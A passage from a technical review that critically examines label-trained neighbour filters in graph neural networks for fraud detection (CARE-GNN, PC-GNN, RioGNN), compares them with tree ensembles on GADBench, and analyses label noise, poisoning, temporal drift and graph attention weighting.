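However, if the classifier scores a node wrongly, the filter can keep the wrong neighbours. Suppose the node in the example is a fraudster who has disguised his features so well that his score is −0.4 instead of 0.8. CARE-GNN would then keep the two neighbours with the closest scores, −0.5 and 0.1, and discard the two most suspicious ones, which could have exposed him. Liu, Sun and Zhang (2022), in *Improving Fraud Detection via Hierarchical Attention-based Graph Neural Network*, make this objection to similarity filters in general. A well-disguised fraudster most resembles honest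 users and other well-disguised fraudsters, so a filter that keeps similar neighbours removes the evidence against him.

The similarity measure is also limited to two classes. A single score can rank nodes from honest to fraudulent, but the subjects in a seven-subject citation network have no such order. The released code supports only binary classification.

### Why the classifier has its own loss

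The network's error on its main task is a poor training signal for this classifier. The classifier affects that error only through the choice of neighbours, and selecting the top half of a ranking provides no useful gradient. Dou and colleagues add that a filter that starts out bad in the first layer hampers all later layers, so the errors passed back do little to improve it. They therefore train the classifier directly on the labels, with a separate loss.

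The formula printed for this loss is

$$-\log\left(y_v \cdot \sigma(\mathrm{MLP}(h_v))\right)$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for a fraudulent node and 0 for an honest one, $\mathrm{MLP}$ is the classifier and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes its output. For every honest node this is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The text calls the loss cross-entropy, and the ordinary form of cross-entropy is

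$$-\left[y_v \log p_v + (1 - y_v)\log(1 - p_v)\right]$$

where $p_v$ is the estimated probability of fraud. Cheng and colleagues print this version for their copy of the measure. The tanh score also has to become a probability first, for example through $p_v = (1 + s_v)/2$. A score of 0.8 then means a 90% probability of fraud, which costs 0.11 if the node is fraudulent and 2.30 if it is honest.

The full objective adds three terms:

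$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}^{(1)} + \lambda_2 \|\Theta\|_2$$

The first term is the network's classification loss, the second is the label loss of the filter's classifier, and the third keeps the model's parameters $\Theta$ small. Dou and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 2, the value that worked best on Yelp, so the label loss counts twice as much as the network's loss.

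The superscript (1) means that only the first layer's classifier gets a label loss, on the grounds that the first selection of neighbours affects everything after it. It is unclear what would train the classifiers in later layers. This did not affect the main experiments, in which CARE-GNN had only one layer. The average node in these graphs has more than 150 neighbours, and extra layers hardly improved the results.

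### Adjusting the share of neighbours to keep

CARE-GNN keeps a share $p_r$ of each node's neighbours under each relation $r$, or kind of link. The Yelp and Amazon graphs each have three relations and therefore three shares. Gradient descent cannot set these shares, so Dou and colleagues use a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to rewards.

Every share starts at 0.5. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the program computes the average distance between the fraudulent training nodes and their retained neighbours. If this average has fallen or stayed the same since the previous epoch, the reward is +1 and the share rises by 0.02. Otherwise, the reward is −1 and the share falls by 0.02. The adjustment ends once the rewards from the last ten epochs add up to between −2 and 2.

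The average includes only fraudulent nodes, but the resulting shares apply to all nodes. The stated reasons are that missing a fraudster does more harm than suspecting an honest user, that honest nodes already provide plenty of information, and that training is faster this way.

The average distance can fall without the kept neighbours becoming more similar, because it depends on the classifier's scores, which change during training. If all five scores in the example halve, the average distance to the two kept neighbours falls from 0.075 to 0.0375. The program gives a reward of +1, although the ranking and the kept neighbours are the same. The distance can also rise when the classifier improves, because the classifier pushes the scores of fraudulent and honest nodes further apart. Distances grew during training in Dou and colleagues' experiments. They attribute this to the network spreading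 the nodes over a wider range.

The rule also makes the share move back and forth even if the scores stay fixed. The filter keeps the closest neighbours first, so a larger share raises the average distance or leaves it unchanged. In the example, keeping two neighbours gives an average of 0.075 and keeping three gives 0.283. Moving from two to three therefore gives a reward of −1, and the program goes back to two. That lowers the average and gives a reward of +1, so the program moves up to three again. The rewards alternate, their sum stays near zero, and the adjustment ends close to where it began. The same would happen from almost any starting point, so any lasting movement must come from changes in the scores. Dou and colleagues describe the final shares as optimal, but the stopping rule shows only that rises and falls have balanced.

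CARE-GNN also uses the shares to combine the relations. It averages the kept neighbours under each relation, multiplies each average by that relation's share, and adds the results to the node's own vector. A relation that keeps a larger share of its neighbours therefore has more influence.

Dou and colleagues have withdrawn a conclusion they used to defend this shortcut. They had tested a variant that learned separate weights for the relations, and the weights appeared to converge to the same value, which suggested that learning them was unnecessary after filtering. They later found an error in the variant's code, and the weights do not converge after the correction.

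### The limit of a fixed share

Keeping a fixed share of neighbours also limits how many differently labelled neighbours the filter can remove. Suppose a fraudster has 100 neighbours, five of them fraudulent, and the filter keeps half. Even if it ranks all five at the top, the other 45 it keeps are honest, so 90% of the kept neighbours have a different label from the fraudster, compared with 95% without a filter.

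If a share $s$ of a node's neighbours have its label and the filter keeps a larger share $p$ of the neighbours, at most $s/p$ of those kept can have that label. By the corrected figures, about 18% of a fraudulent review's neighbours are fraudulent under the two Yelp relations that link reviews of the same product. If a filter keeps half of these neighbours, at least 63% of the reviews it keeps are honest.

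Keeping a smaller share of neighbours would suit fraudsters better but honest nodes worse. On Yelp as a whole, a share of 0.195 would match the average fraction of a fraudulent review's neighbours that are also fraudulent, but it would remove more than three quarters of the typical honest review's good neighbours. That loss may not matter much for an honest review with 150 neighbours, which would still have about 29, but a node with only five could be left with one.

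A cut-off on the distance would avoid the limit. If the filter kept every neighbour within a distance of 0.3, a fraudster with five similar neighbours out of 100 would keep those five, and an honest node would keep most of its neighbours. GraphConsis works this way, but someone has to choose the cut-off, which is difficult with a trained measure because a distance of 0.3 can represent a different degree of similarity after every epoch.

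### Results on Yelp and Amazon

Dou and colleagues tested CARE-GNN on the Yelp and Amazon review graphs, training it on 5% to 40% of the labels. Because fraud is rare, they used equal numbers of honest and fraudulent nodes in each training batch, but kept the natural proportions in the test data. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

| Model | Yelp, 5% of labels | Yelp, 40% of labels | Amazon, 5% of labels | Amazon, 40% of labels |
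|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 54.98 | 52.47 | 74.44 | 74.34 |
| GraphConsis | 61.58 | 62.07 | 85.46 | 85.50 |
| CARE-GNN | 71.26 | 75.70 | 89.54 | 89.73 |

On Yelp, the GCN is barely better than chance. With 40% of the labels used for training, CARE-GNN leads GraphConsis by more than 13 points on Yelp and about 4 on Amazon. Extra labels help CARE-GNN somewhat on Yelp but hardly at all on Amazon.

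These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the filter because the models also differ in other ways. The GCN ran on a graph that merged all the relations, while CARE-GNN treated them separately and added the node's own vector to the combined neighbours, which can limit the damage even without a filter.

A closer test compared three versions of CARE-GNN that differed only in the share of neighbours they kept. One adjusted the shares as described, one always kept half, and one kept all neighbours. The version with adjusted shares learned faster, and its AUC was higher and steadier during training. This is the best evidence in the paper that selecting neighbours helps, although the paper shows the results only as plotted curves, without final figures. The test also left out small fixed shares such as 10% or 20%, which would be closer to the share of fraudulent neighbours around a fraudster.

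Dou and colleagues also tested the filter's classifier by itself, as a fraud detector that uses only a node's own features. The full network did better on Yelp, so the neighbours added useful information. On Amazon, the classifier did about as well as the full network. They conclude that Amazon's features are informative enough to identify fraudsters. The high AUC on Amazon is therefore no evidence of good filtering, since a model that uses no information from neighbours can nearly match it.

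The paper's scores may also be too high because it reports "the best testing results after thirty epochs". The best of several noisy test scores is likely to be high partly by chance, so a fair procedure picks the epoch with a separate validation set. If ten scores varied independently around the same average with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would exceed the average by about 1.5 points. Scores from successive epochs of one model are not independent, so the bias is probably smaller, and it may have raised the competing models' scores too. It is too small to explain a lead of 13 points, but it could explain the differences of about a point between CARE-GNN and its own variants.

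### PC-GNN

*Pick and Choose* (Liu, Ao and colleagues, 2021) keeps CARE-GNN's similarity measure but changes the method around it. Its model, PC-GNN, is designed to handle the imbalance between rare fraudsters and common honest users, and has two main steps.

The "pick" step selects the nodes for each round of training. A node's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the frequency of its class, so on Yelp a fraudulent review is about six times as likely to be picked as an honest review with similar links.

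The "choose" step removes distant neighbours, as CARE-GNN does, but it also links fraudulent nodes to other fraudulent nodes that have similar scores and are not already connected to them. This helps with fraudsters who avoid contact with each other, which removing edges cannot do. However, adding neighbours requires the labels of both nodes, so a new, unlabelled fraudster would not get them.

PC-GNN does not use reinforcement learning. It always keeps the closest half of each neighbourhood, so the limitation of keeping a fixed share applies to it fully. The paper gives the label loss as ordinary cross-entropy.

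Liu, Ao and colleagues tested all the models again with 40% of the labels for training and another 20% for validation, and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives the AUC in per cent.

| Model | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 59.8 | 83.7 |
| GraphConsis | 69.8 | 87.4 |
| CARE-GNN | 76.2 | 90.7 |
| PC-GNN without "pick" | 78.4 | 94.7 |
| PC-GNN without "choose" | 78.5 | 95.3 |
| PC-GNN | 79.9 | 95.9 |

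CARE-GNN did slightly better than in its original paper, which suggests that choosing the best test result had not inflated the original score by much. But the other models improved more, so CARE-GNN's lead over GraphConsis on Yelp shrank from 13.6 points to 6.4, and its lead over the GCN on Amazon shrank from 15.4 to 7.0. The data may not be identical, since the PC-GNN paper lists 100 features per node, whereas CARE-GNN used 32 on Yelp and 25 on Amazon.

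The version without "choose" uses every original neighbour, but its AUC is only 1.4 points below the full model's on Yelp and 0.6 points below on Amazon. With balanced training data, it also beats CARE-GNN, the best-known filter, on both graphs without filtering neighbours. The gap to the full model cannot be attributed to filtering alone, because "choose" also adds neighbours.

Liu, Ao and colleagues also used two graphs of customers of an online credit service run by Alibaba, where fewer than 1% of users fail to repay. On the first graph, the "choose" step raised the AUC only from 81.3% to 81.9%, but it raised the G-mean from 43.6% to 66.5%. The G-mean is the geometric mean of the share of defaulters that the model flags and the share of other users that it leaves unflagged. Unlike the AUC, it depends on the cut-off score above which the model flags a user. For a GCN on Yelp, changing only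 the cut-off, to 0.2, raised the G-mean from 4.8% to 43.7% and left the AUC unchanged. The G-mean gain from "choose" may therefore come more from scores being better placed around the cut-off than from a better ranking of users.

### RioGNN

*Reinforced Neighborhood Selection Guided Multi-Relational Graph Neural Networks*, which shares several authors with the CARE-GNN paper, argues that CARE-GNN's search for the shares tends to get stuck at a value that is only locally the best. Its model, RioGNN, also keeps the similarity measure but searches in stages. For Yelp reviews by the same user, it first tried shares between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1 and settled on 0.9, then searched in steps of 0.01 and settled on 0.99. RioGNN also applies the label loss in every layer, which gives later classifiers the training signal they lacked in CARE-GNN.

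The reward is now the average similarity of the kept neighbours, whereas CARE-GNN rewarded a fall in their distance. This stops the share of neighbours kept from alternating between two values, but the reward still comes from the classifier's own scores. If those scores were fixed, the reward would be highest when each node kept only its most similar neighbour. The reward also rises if the classifier gives all nodes nearly the same score.

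With 40% of the labels, RioGNN reached an AUC of 83.5% on Yelp and 96.2% on Amazon. The paper compares this with 75.7% and 89.7% for CARE-GNN. The CARE-GNN figures are identical to those in the 2020 paper, which were the best results after thirty epochs, whereas RioGNN's are the best test results in 500 epochs.

Two other results suggest that the new search explains only part of the gain. A variant of RioGNN that used CARE-GNN's type of reinforcement learning but kept the staged search still reached 78.7% on Yelp and 95.5% on Amazon. On a graph of hospital visits, where the task was to identify patients with diabetes, RioGNN scored only 1.3 points higher than CARE-GNN (82.6% against 81.3%). For this task, the paper reports the best of 700 epochs for its models.

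It seems unlikely that the search finds the right number of neighbours, because keeping very different shares of them gave nearly the same results. On Yelp, RioGNN kept 99% of the neighbours by the same user, and 9.3% and 78.7% under the two product relations. A variant that searched in a single stage kept 89%, 0.1% and 97.8%, and its AUC was practically the same, at 83.6%. On the hospital graph, RioGNN's four shares ranged from 26% to 96%, while a variant that kept between 35% and 37% under every relation scored within 0.1 points of it.

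Some of these shares also leave most of the wrong neighbours in place. Keeping 78.7% of the neighbours under a Yelp product relation means that at least 76% of a fraudulent review's kept neighbours are honest, by the $s/p$ limit. On Amazon, RioGNN kept 99.97% of the neighbours under one relation, although on average no more than 17% of a fraudster's neighbours are fraudulent under any relation there. RioGNN reached its highest AUC on Amazon, so its success there cannot depend on removing most of the cross-class edges.

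## How label-trained filters fare against simple baselines and imperfect labels

The papers on CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and RioGNN mainly compared their models with other graph neural networks. This leaves out ordinary classifiers that ignore the graph or use only a simple summary of it, which take less compute. Label-trained filters also depend on having enough correct labels and on new fraud resembling the fraud in their training data.

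### GADBench

*GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 models on ten graphs with real anomalies, such as fake reviews, banned users and overdue loans. In one setting, the models trained on 40% to 70% of the labelled nodes, depending on the graph. In the other, they trained on only 100 labelled nodes, 20 anomalous and 80 normal, and the results are averages over ten random splits.

The benchmark's most informative measure is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged nodes that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent nodes that the model flags. A random ranking has an AUPRC of roughly the fraud rate, which is 14.5% on Yelp. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model ranks the only ten anomalies among 1,000 nodes in places 11 to 20. Its AUC is 99% but its AUPRC is 33%, and an investigator who checked the top ten nodes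 would find none of them.

The strongest models were tree ensembles. A decision tree classifies a node by asking yes-or-no questions about single features, and an ensemble combines many such trees. A random forest trains its trees separately, while XGBoost adds them one at a time to correct earlier errors. Neither uses the graph, so Tang and colleagues built two variants, RF-Graph and XGB-Graph, which also receive the average features of a node's neighbours and of its neighbours' neighbours. This averaging has no trained parameters and does not filter neighbours. On Yelp, it increases the number of features per node from 32 to 96.

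The table gives the AUPRC in per cent after tuning, with the larger training sets. Elliptic is a graph of Bitcoin transactions and T-Social is a social network. The average leaves out T-Social, on which two of the models could not finish training within a day.

| Model | Uses the graph | Amazon | Yelp | Elliptic | T-Social | Average of the other nine graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (a plain neural network) | no | 87.3 | 47.7 | 43.8 | 9.7 | 44.5 |
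| XGBoost | no | 91.9 | 84.0 | 76.9 | 16.6 | 55.0 |
| GCN | yes | 45.7 | 20.9 | 25.4 | 76.4 | 36.4 |
| PC-GNN | yes | 89.3 | 44.5 | 42.7 | 80.3 | 46.7 |
| XGB-Graph | yes | 93.3 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 97.3 | 59.0 |

XGB-Graph beat PC-GNN on nine of the ten graphs. Even XGBoost without the graph beat PC-GNN on five, including both review graphs, but it did far worse on T-Social, where the links clearly matter.

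Adding unfiltered neighbour averages improved XGBoost on every graph except Reddit. On Yelp the gain was seven points, even though on average about 80% of a fraudulent review's neighbours are honest. A tree ensemble can use the averages without a filter because it keeps them in separate columns from the node's own features, whereas a GCN blends the two.

Tang and colleagues suggest another reason for the trees' success. Anomalies often form several scattered clusters mixed in with normal nodes. Trees can separate them with jagged boundaries, while the last layers of a GNN tend to draw smooth ones. They illustrated this on two-dimensional projections of the data, which may not reflect the full feature space. The GNNs were more competitive on the three graphs whose features come only from text.

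These results compare whole models, so they can't isolate the effect of a filter. The model in the PC-GNN row may not include a label-trained filter. Tang and colleagues describe its distance function as learnable but list only cosine and Euclidean distance as settings. A later benchmark, *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH* (2026), also uses the name PC-GNN for a version that weights edges by the cosine similarity of node vectors.

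A closer comparison is between BWGNN, which keeps all edges, and GHRN, which deletes edges it predicts are cross-class. The two have similar settings in GADBench, and GHRN deletes 1.5% of the edges by default. After tuning, both averaged 49.6% AUPRC. GHRN did better on Elliptic (43.9% against 29.3%) and worse on Yelp (55.4% against 61.5%).

### CARE-GNN in GADBench and later tests

CARE-GNN is built for graphs with several kinds of links, so Tang and colleagues tested it only on Amazon and Yelp. They did not tune it. With the larger training sets, its AUPRC was 72.6% on Amazon and 81.1% on Yelp, compared with 92.6% and 87.0% for an untuned XGB-Graph.

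With 100 labels, CARE-GNN appears to beat XGB-Graph easily on Yelp, with an AUC of 91.2% against 64.0%. This result is hard to believe because CARE-GNN reached only 71.3% in the original paper, where Dou and colleagues trained it on 5% of the Yelp labels, or about 2,300 reviews. GADBench does not explain the difference.

Two papers from 2025 report AUCs for CARE-GNN on Yelp that are close to the original values. *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning* (2025) reports 76.9%, and *SCFCRC* (2025) reports 78.5%. *SCFCRC* also reports an average precision of 39.7% for CARE-GNN and 48.0% for PC-GNN. GADBench calculates AUPRC as average precision, but its figure for CARE-GNN is 81.1%, about twice as high, so its Yelp results for this model should be given little weight in either setting. If the later figures are right, CARE-GNN performs far worse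 than XGBoost on Yelp, even though XGBoost does not use the links. The training sets differ, but extra labels helped CARE-GNN too little in the original tests to explain such a gap.

Tree ensembles have also done well elsewhere. In *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025), gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, beat all the GNNs in a test on company data. Adding information from neighbours raised its score by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

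Money laundering is a counterexample, with GNNs beating XGBoost in two papers. The best GNN in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) had an AUPRC of 64.9%, while XGBoost had 38.5%. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026), the best GNN had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of at least 0.56 on both versions of the data, while XGBoost had at most 0.19. The graph may matter more here because laundering often involves a chain of transfers that look ordinary one by one. In the first paper, XGBoost received node and edge features but no neighbour averages, so XGB-Graph might have done better. Neither result concerns a neighbour filter.

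### How a filter inherits its classifier's mistakes

A label-trained filter is limited by the accuracy of its classifier. Suppose there are two classes, and the filter keeps an edge if the classifier predicts the same label for both ends. Suppose also that the classifier mislabels any node with probability $e$, whatever its class, and that its errors at the two ends are independent.

The filter then misjudges an edge exactly when one end is wrong and the other is right. If both are wrong, a same-class edge still gets two matching labels and a cross-class edge still gets two different ones. The probability of a misjudged edge is therefore

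$$q = e(1-e) + (1-e)e = 2e(1-e)$$

$q$ is both the chance that the filter passes a cross-class edge and the chance that it cuts a same-class edge. When the classifier's error rate is 10%, $q$ is 18%.

If a share $s$ of a node's neighbours have its label, the expected share after filtering is

$$\frac{s(1-q)}{s(1-q) + (1-s)q}$$

If a fraudster has 100 neighbours, five of them fraudulent, the filter keeps on average 4.1 of the five and 17.1 of the 95 honest ones. This raises the fraudulent share from 5% to about 19%, but most of the kept neighbours are still honest.

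The 19% pools many such fraudsters, but the filter works worst for well-disguised ones, because all of a fraudster's edges depend on the same prediction about him. If the classifier recognises him, which happens 90% of the time, the filter keeps on average 4.5 fraudulent and 9.5 honest neighbours, so 32% of those it keeps are fraudulent. If the classifier mistakes him for an honest user, the filter keeps on average 0.5 fraudulent and 85.5 honest neighbours, so less than 1% are fraudulent.

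Half of the pooled neighbours would share the fraudster's label only if $q$ fell to 5%. That requires a classifier with an error rate of about 2.6%, and a graph would add little to one that accurate.

Assuming equal error rates for both classes is optimistic. Because most Yelp reviews are honest, a classifier that misses 40% of fraudulent reviews and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones also has an overall error rate of about 10% there. But with this classifier, a cross-class edge passes the filter with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 41%, and an edge between two fraudsters passes with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. For the fraudster with five fraudulent neighbours in 100, filtering raises the fraudulent share only from 5% to about 6%.

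Mistakes at the two ends of an edge may also be correlated, because linked nodes often resemble each other and the classifier tends to give them the same label, right or wrong. This protects same-class edges but lets more cross-class edges through. With an error rate of 10% at each end, the chance that exactly one end is wrong can't exceed 20%, so at most 19 of the 95 honest neighbours would pass on average, compared with 17.1 under independence. If correlation also halved the number of fraudulent neighbours wrongly removed, the pooled share would still be about 19%. Correlation therefore matters less here than a high error rate on fraudsters.

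CARE-GNN and PC-GNN rank neighbours by the classifier's scores instead of comparing predicted labels, so these percentages do not apply to them exactly. The formula also changes with more than two classes, because two wrong predictions can differ from each other.

### Few labels

GADBench compared fraud classifiers trained on only 100 labels, 20 of them fraud. Without tuning, the average AUPRC over its ten graphs was 43.4% for RF-Graph, 38.9% for a random forest without the graph, 32.9% for PC-GNN and 31.3% for the MLP.

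Neighbour averages did not always help in this setting. They lowered the random forest's AUPRC from 81.9% to 70.7% on Amazon and from 27.4% to 23.6% on Yelp. Misleading neighbours could explain the drop, and so could tripling the number of features with so few labelled examples. A good filter would help only with misleading neighbours, and it would have to learn from the same 100 labels.

Filters that learn from pairs of nodes run short of labels even sooner. LAGCN, for example, trains on edges between two labelled nodes. If a random 1% of nodes have labels, about one edge in 10,000 has a label at both ends. Cora has about 5,000 edges, so the expected number of training pairs is 0.5. A classifier for single nodes would have 27 examples.

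Removing edges also does more harm when labels are scarce. A two-layer GNN learns only from nodes within two steps of a labelled one. Dai, Jin and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robust Graph Neural Networks for Noisy Graphs with Sparse Labels* that with 1% of nodes labelled, about 80% of the nodes in CiteSeer were beyond that range. Adding twice as many random edges as the graph already had reduced this share to about 30%. A filter that deletes edges increases it, which counts against premise 4.

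Their own method, RS-GNN, does not use node labels to judge edges. It learns edge weights by predicting the graph's existing links from node features, then removes edges with low weights and adds new ones between similar nodes. The table gives percentage accuracy with 1% of nodes labelled. The attack was Metattack, a poisoning method, with a budget of 15%.

| Graph | GCN | Jaccard filter | RS-GNN |
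|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, original | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.3 |
| Cora, attacked | 26.8 | 48.3 | 70.8 |
| CiteSeer, original | 64.8 | 62.2 | 71.2 |
| CiteSeer, attacked | 26.6 | 57.9 | 68.0 |

The gain on the original graphs suggests that RS-GNN does more than remove bad edges. It also adds edges and encourages nodes with a strong predicted link to have similar labels. Dai and colleagues found that accuracy on Cora fell when they switched off either of these features. RS-GNN's advantage over a fixed formula was much smaller on PubMed, where they labelled 10% of the nodes. Under attack, it reached 86.3% and the Jaccard filter 84.4%. These results show that a learned filter can work with few labels if its training signal comes from elsewhere, but the experiments did not include a label-trained filter such as LAGCN or CARE-GNN.

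### Wrong labels

Wrong labels affect a label-trained filter twice, because both the filter and the network that uses its output learn from them. Filters that learn from pairs are again affected more. With two classes, an edge is wrongly marked as matching or non-matching whenever exactly one of its two labels is wrong. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped at random, this happens for 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the training pairs, by the same formula as before.

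Dai, Aggarwal and Wang (2021), in *NRGNN*, measured how wrong labels affect an unfiltered GCN. They labelled 5% of the nodes in Cora and changed some of the labels at random. Accuracy was 77.9% with 10% of the labels wrong, 72.8% with 20% and 65.6% with 30%.

Dai and colleagues' NRGNN adds edges between unlabelled nodes and similar labelled ones, so that correct labels can outweigh wrong ones. Suppose a correctly labelled neighbour gives a node's true class a score of 0.9, a wrongly labelled one gives it 0.1 and an unlabelled one gives it 0.6. If a label is correct with probability $p$, a labelled neighbour contributes $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 0.6 if $p$ exceeds 0.625. Dai and colleagues proved a general version of this condition, assuming that nodes with similar features belong to the same class.

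NRGNN also uses its confident predictions for some unlabelled nodes as extra labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, it raised accuracy from 72.8% to 80.4% on Cora and from 64.9% to 70.1% on CiteSeer. But it keeps every original edge, so these results are not evidence that a neighbour filter can withstand wrong labels.

Real labelling errors are often not random. The Yelp labels come from Yelp's own system, which marks reviews as recommended or filtered. If that system regularly misses one kind of fake review, a classifier trained on its decisions will learn to miss it too. The test labels have the same error, so detecting these fakes could lower a model's measured accuracy.

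In label poisoning, an attacker causes such errors deliberately. The Amazon labels depend on how many people found a user's reviews helpful, so a fraudster's accomplices could make him look honest by marking his reviews as helpful. With only 20 fraudulent examples, changing four labels would corrupt a fifth of them. The filter might then treat similar fraudsters as honest and remove their links to other fraudsters. Experiments with random errors can understate this threat, because an attacker can choose to change the labels that would do the most damage.

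### Fraud that changes over time

A classifier trained on last year's fraud may fail to detect this year's. If its error rate rises from 10% to 30%, the share of edges that a label-agreement filter misjudges rises from 18% to 42%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Cosine similarity cannot become outdated in this way because it is not trained on labels, although feature camouflage can still defeat it.

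Transactions in the Elliptic graph fall into 49 periods of about two weeks, with no links between periods, so models can be trained on earlier data and tested on later data. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, trained models on the first 34 periods and tested them on the other 15. A random forest had an F1 score of 0.821, GraphSAGE 0.689, an MLP 0.549 and a GCN 0.503. A graph attention network, which learns a weight for each neighbour, scored 0.610.

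The random forest used some graph information, because 71 of the 165 features already summarise a transaction's neighbours. In that respect it resembles RF-Graph. Maganti used F1 on the test period to decide when to stop training the neural networks. This should have helped the networks, so it cannot explain the random forest's lead.

The performance of every model Maganti plotted over time collapsed after period 42. The share of illicit transactions fell from 11.1% in that period to 1.8% in the next and 0.3% three periods later. Maganti links this drop to the closure of illegal online markets. A detector with a fixed cut-off cannot adapt to such a change, and a neighbour filter does not address it directly.

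Maganti also reports that GraphSAGE did better with randomly rewired edges (F1 0.380) than with the real ones (0.290), and concludes that the real edges are harmful. But these scores match a different set-up, in which GraphSAGE scored only 0.294 and also processed the later transactions, without their labels, during training. In the stricter test, the real edges helped a little. A random forest scored an F1 of 0.684 on vectors from a network that used the edges, and 0.649 on vectors from an otherwise identical network that did not.

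Tang and colleagues found a similar collapse when they hid Elliptic's test nodes from the models during training. BWGNN's AUPRC fell from 86.6% to 22.5%. GHRN's fell from 86.6% to 25.4%, so its deletion of suspected cross-class edges did little to prevent the collapse. XGB-Graph fell only from 89.6% to 76.2%. The two settings probably also divided the data differently, since the GCN scored 73.9% with the test nodes visible, far above its tuned result of 25.4% in the main comparison.

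He, Gan and Yu (2026), in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection with Dual-Path Graph Filtering*, test a label-trained filter on later data more directly. They ran PC-GNN with its authors' code on Elliptic, training on periods 1 to 23, tuning on 24 to 34 and testing on 35 to 49. PC-GNN's average precision was 38.7%, compared with 63.7% for GraphSAGE and 35.3% for a GCN. The standard deviation between runs was large, at about ten points for all three models.

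PC-GNN did better than GraphSAGE on two other graphs, for which He and colleagues describe no split by time. Its average precision was 30.5% against GraphSAGE's 17.8% on a graph of Chinese companies, and 34.6% against 25.9% on credit-card transactions. This pattern would fit a filter that becomes outdated as fraud changes.

However, Elliptic is also unusually sparse. A transaction has 2.3 neighbours on average, so a filter that keeps the closest half leaves about one, which could hurt PC-GNN even if fraud never changed. Sparsity does not fully explain the result either, because PC-GNN did well on the company graph, which has fewer than four neighbours per node. He and colleagues did not test PC-GNN on a random split of Elliptic, which would have helped separate the effect of time from that of the graph.

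## Attention weights as a filter trained by the task itself

CARE-GNN's filter has its own classifier and loss, whereas a graph attention network (GAT) computes a weight for every neighbour inside the network and trains these weights together with everything else to reduce errors on the task. Nobody has to define a bad neighbour in advance, because training should lower the weight of any neighbour that causes errors. In practice, such neighbours often keep their weight, even in tasks where every neighbour is useless.

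### How a GAT weighs neighbours

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, score the link from node $v$ to its neighbour $u$ as

$$e_{vu} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_v \,\|\, W h_u]\big)$$

where $\|$ joins two vectors end to end, and training sets both the matrix $W$ and the vector $a$ of attention parameters. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

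$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{w} \exp(e_{vw})}$$

The sum runs over $v$'s neighbours and $v$ itself. If $v$ has a score of 2 and its two neighbours have scores of 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The node's new vector is the weighted sum of the vectors $W h_u$, passed through a non-linear function. A GAT usually runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel.

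Attention is a soft filter because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. The ratio of a neighbour's weight to the node's own is $\exp(e_{vu} - e_{vv})$, so a neighbour whose score is 4.6 below the node's own gets 1% of the node's weight. But 150 such neighbours, roughly the average number in the Yelp and Amazon graphs, would together still hold 60% of the total weight. Reducing their combined share to 1% requires a score difference of 9.6.

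To measure what attention contributes, Veličković and colleagues replaced GAT's learned weights with equal ones. On graphs of interacting proteins, the F1 score fell from 0.973 to 0.934. The best GraphSAGE model scored 0.768, so most of GAT's lead over it came from other parts of the design. On Cora, GAT reached 83.0% accuracy and a GCN of the same width reached 81.4%. *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two networks on Cora over 50 runs, and both averaged 80.8%.

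### One ranking for the whole graph

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that a GAT head ranks neighbours in the same order for every node. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two halves of $a$, the score is

$$e_{vu} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^\top W h_v + a_2^\top W h_u\big)$$

The first term is the same for all of $v$'s neighbours, so only the second term, which does not depend on $v$, affects their order.

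This seriously limits GAT as a filter. Suppose a fraudster and an honest user share two neighbours, one fraudulent and one honest. A similarity filter would rank these neighbours in opposite orders for the two users, but a single GAT head cannot. A head also cannot suppress an edge in both directions, because if it ranks $u$ above $v$, then $v$ gives $u$ at least as much weight as it gives itself.

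Brody and colleagues' corrected version, GATv2, applies the non-linear function before the attention parameters:

$$e_{vu} = a^\top \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W [h_v \,\|\, h_u]\big)$$

"How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?" proves that GATv2 can give the highest attention weight to a different neighbour for each node. In its test problem, each node has to find the one neighbour with a matching attribute and copy its value. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data, and one with eight heads fitted the training data but generalised poorly. GATv2 solved the problem perfectly with one head, even with 100 neighbours.

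GATv2 also lost less accuracy than GAT when Brody and colleagues added random false edges to two large academic graphs, but random edges are an easier test than edges chosen by an attacker. Without the false edges, the models were almost equal on one of these graphs, ogbn-arxiv, with accuracies of 71.9% for GATv2, 71.5% for GAT and 71.7% for a GCN. GraphSAGE, which gives all neighbours equal weight, beat both attention networks on two link-prediction tasks.

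### How attention differs from similarity

Cosine similarity gives two linked nodes one score, but attention gives them two weights, one for each direction. In a citation graph, a paper may give a large weight to a famous paper that it cites, while the famous paper gives it almost none. The two weights can differ because the scoring function treats the two ends of a link differently, and because each node's weights also depend on its other neighbours.

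Attention also need not reward likeness. Ma, Wu and colleagues showed that GATv2 can reproduce a similarity measure based on the weighted distance between two vectors:

$$e_{vu} = -\sum_{f} w_f \, |h_{v,f} - h_{u,f}|$$

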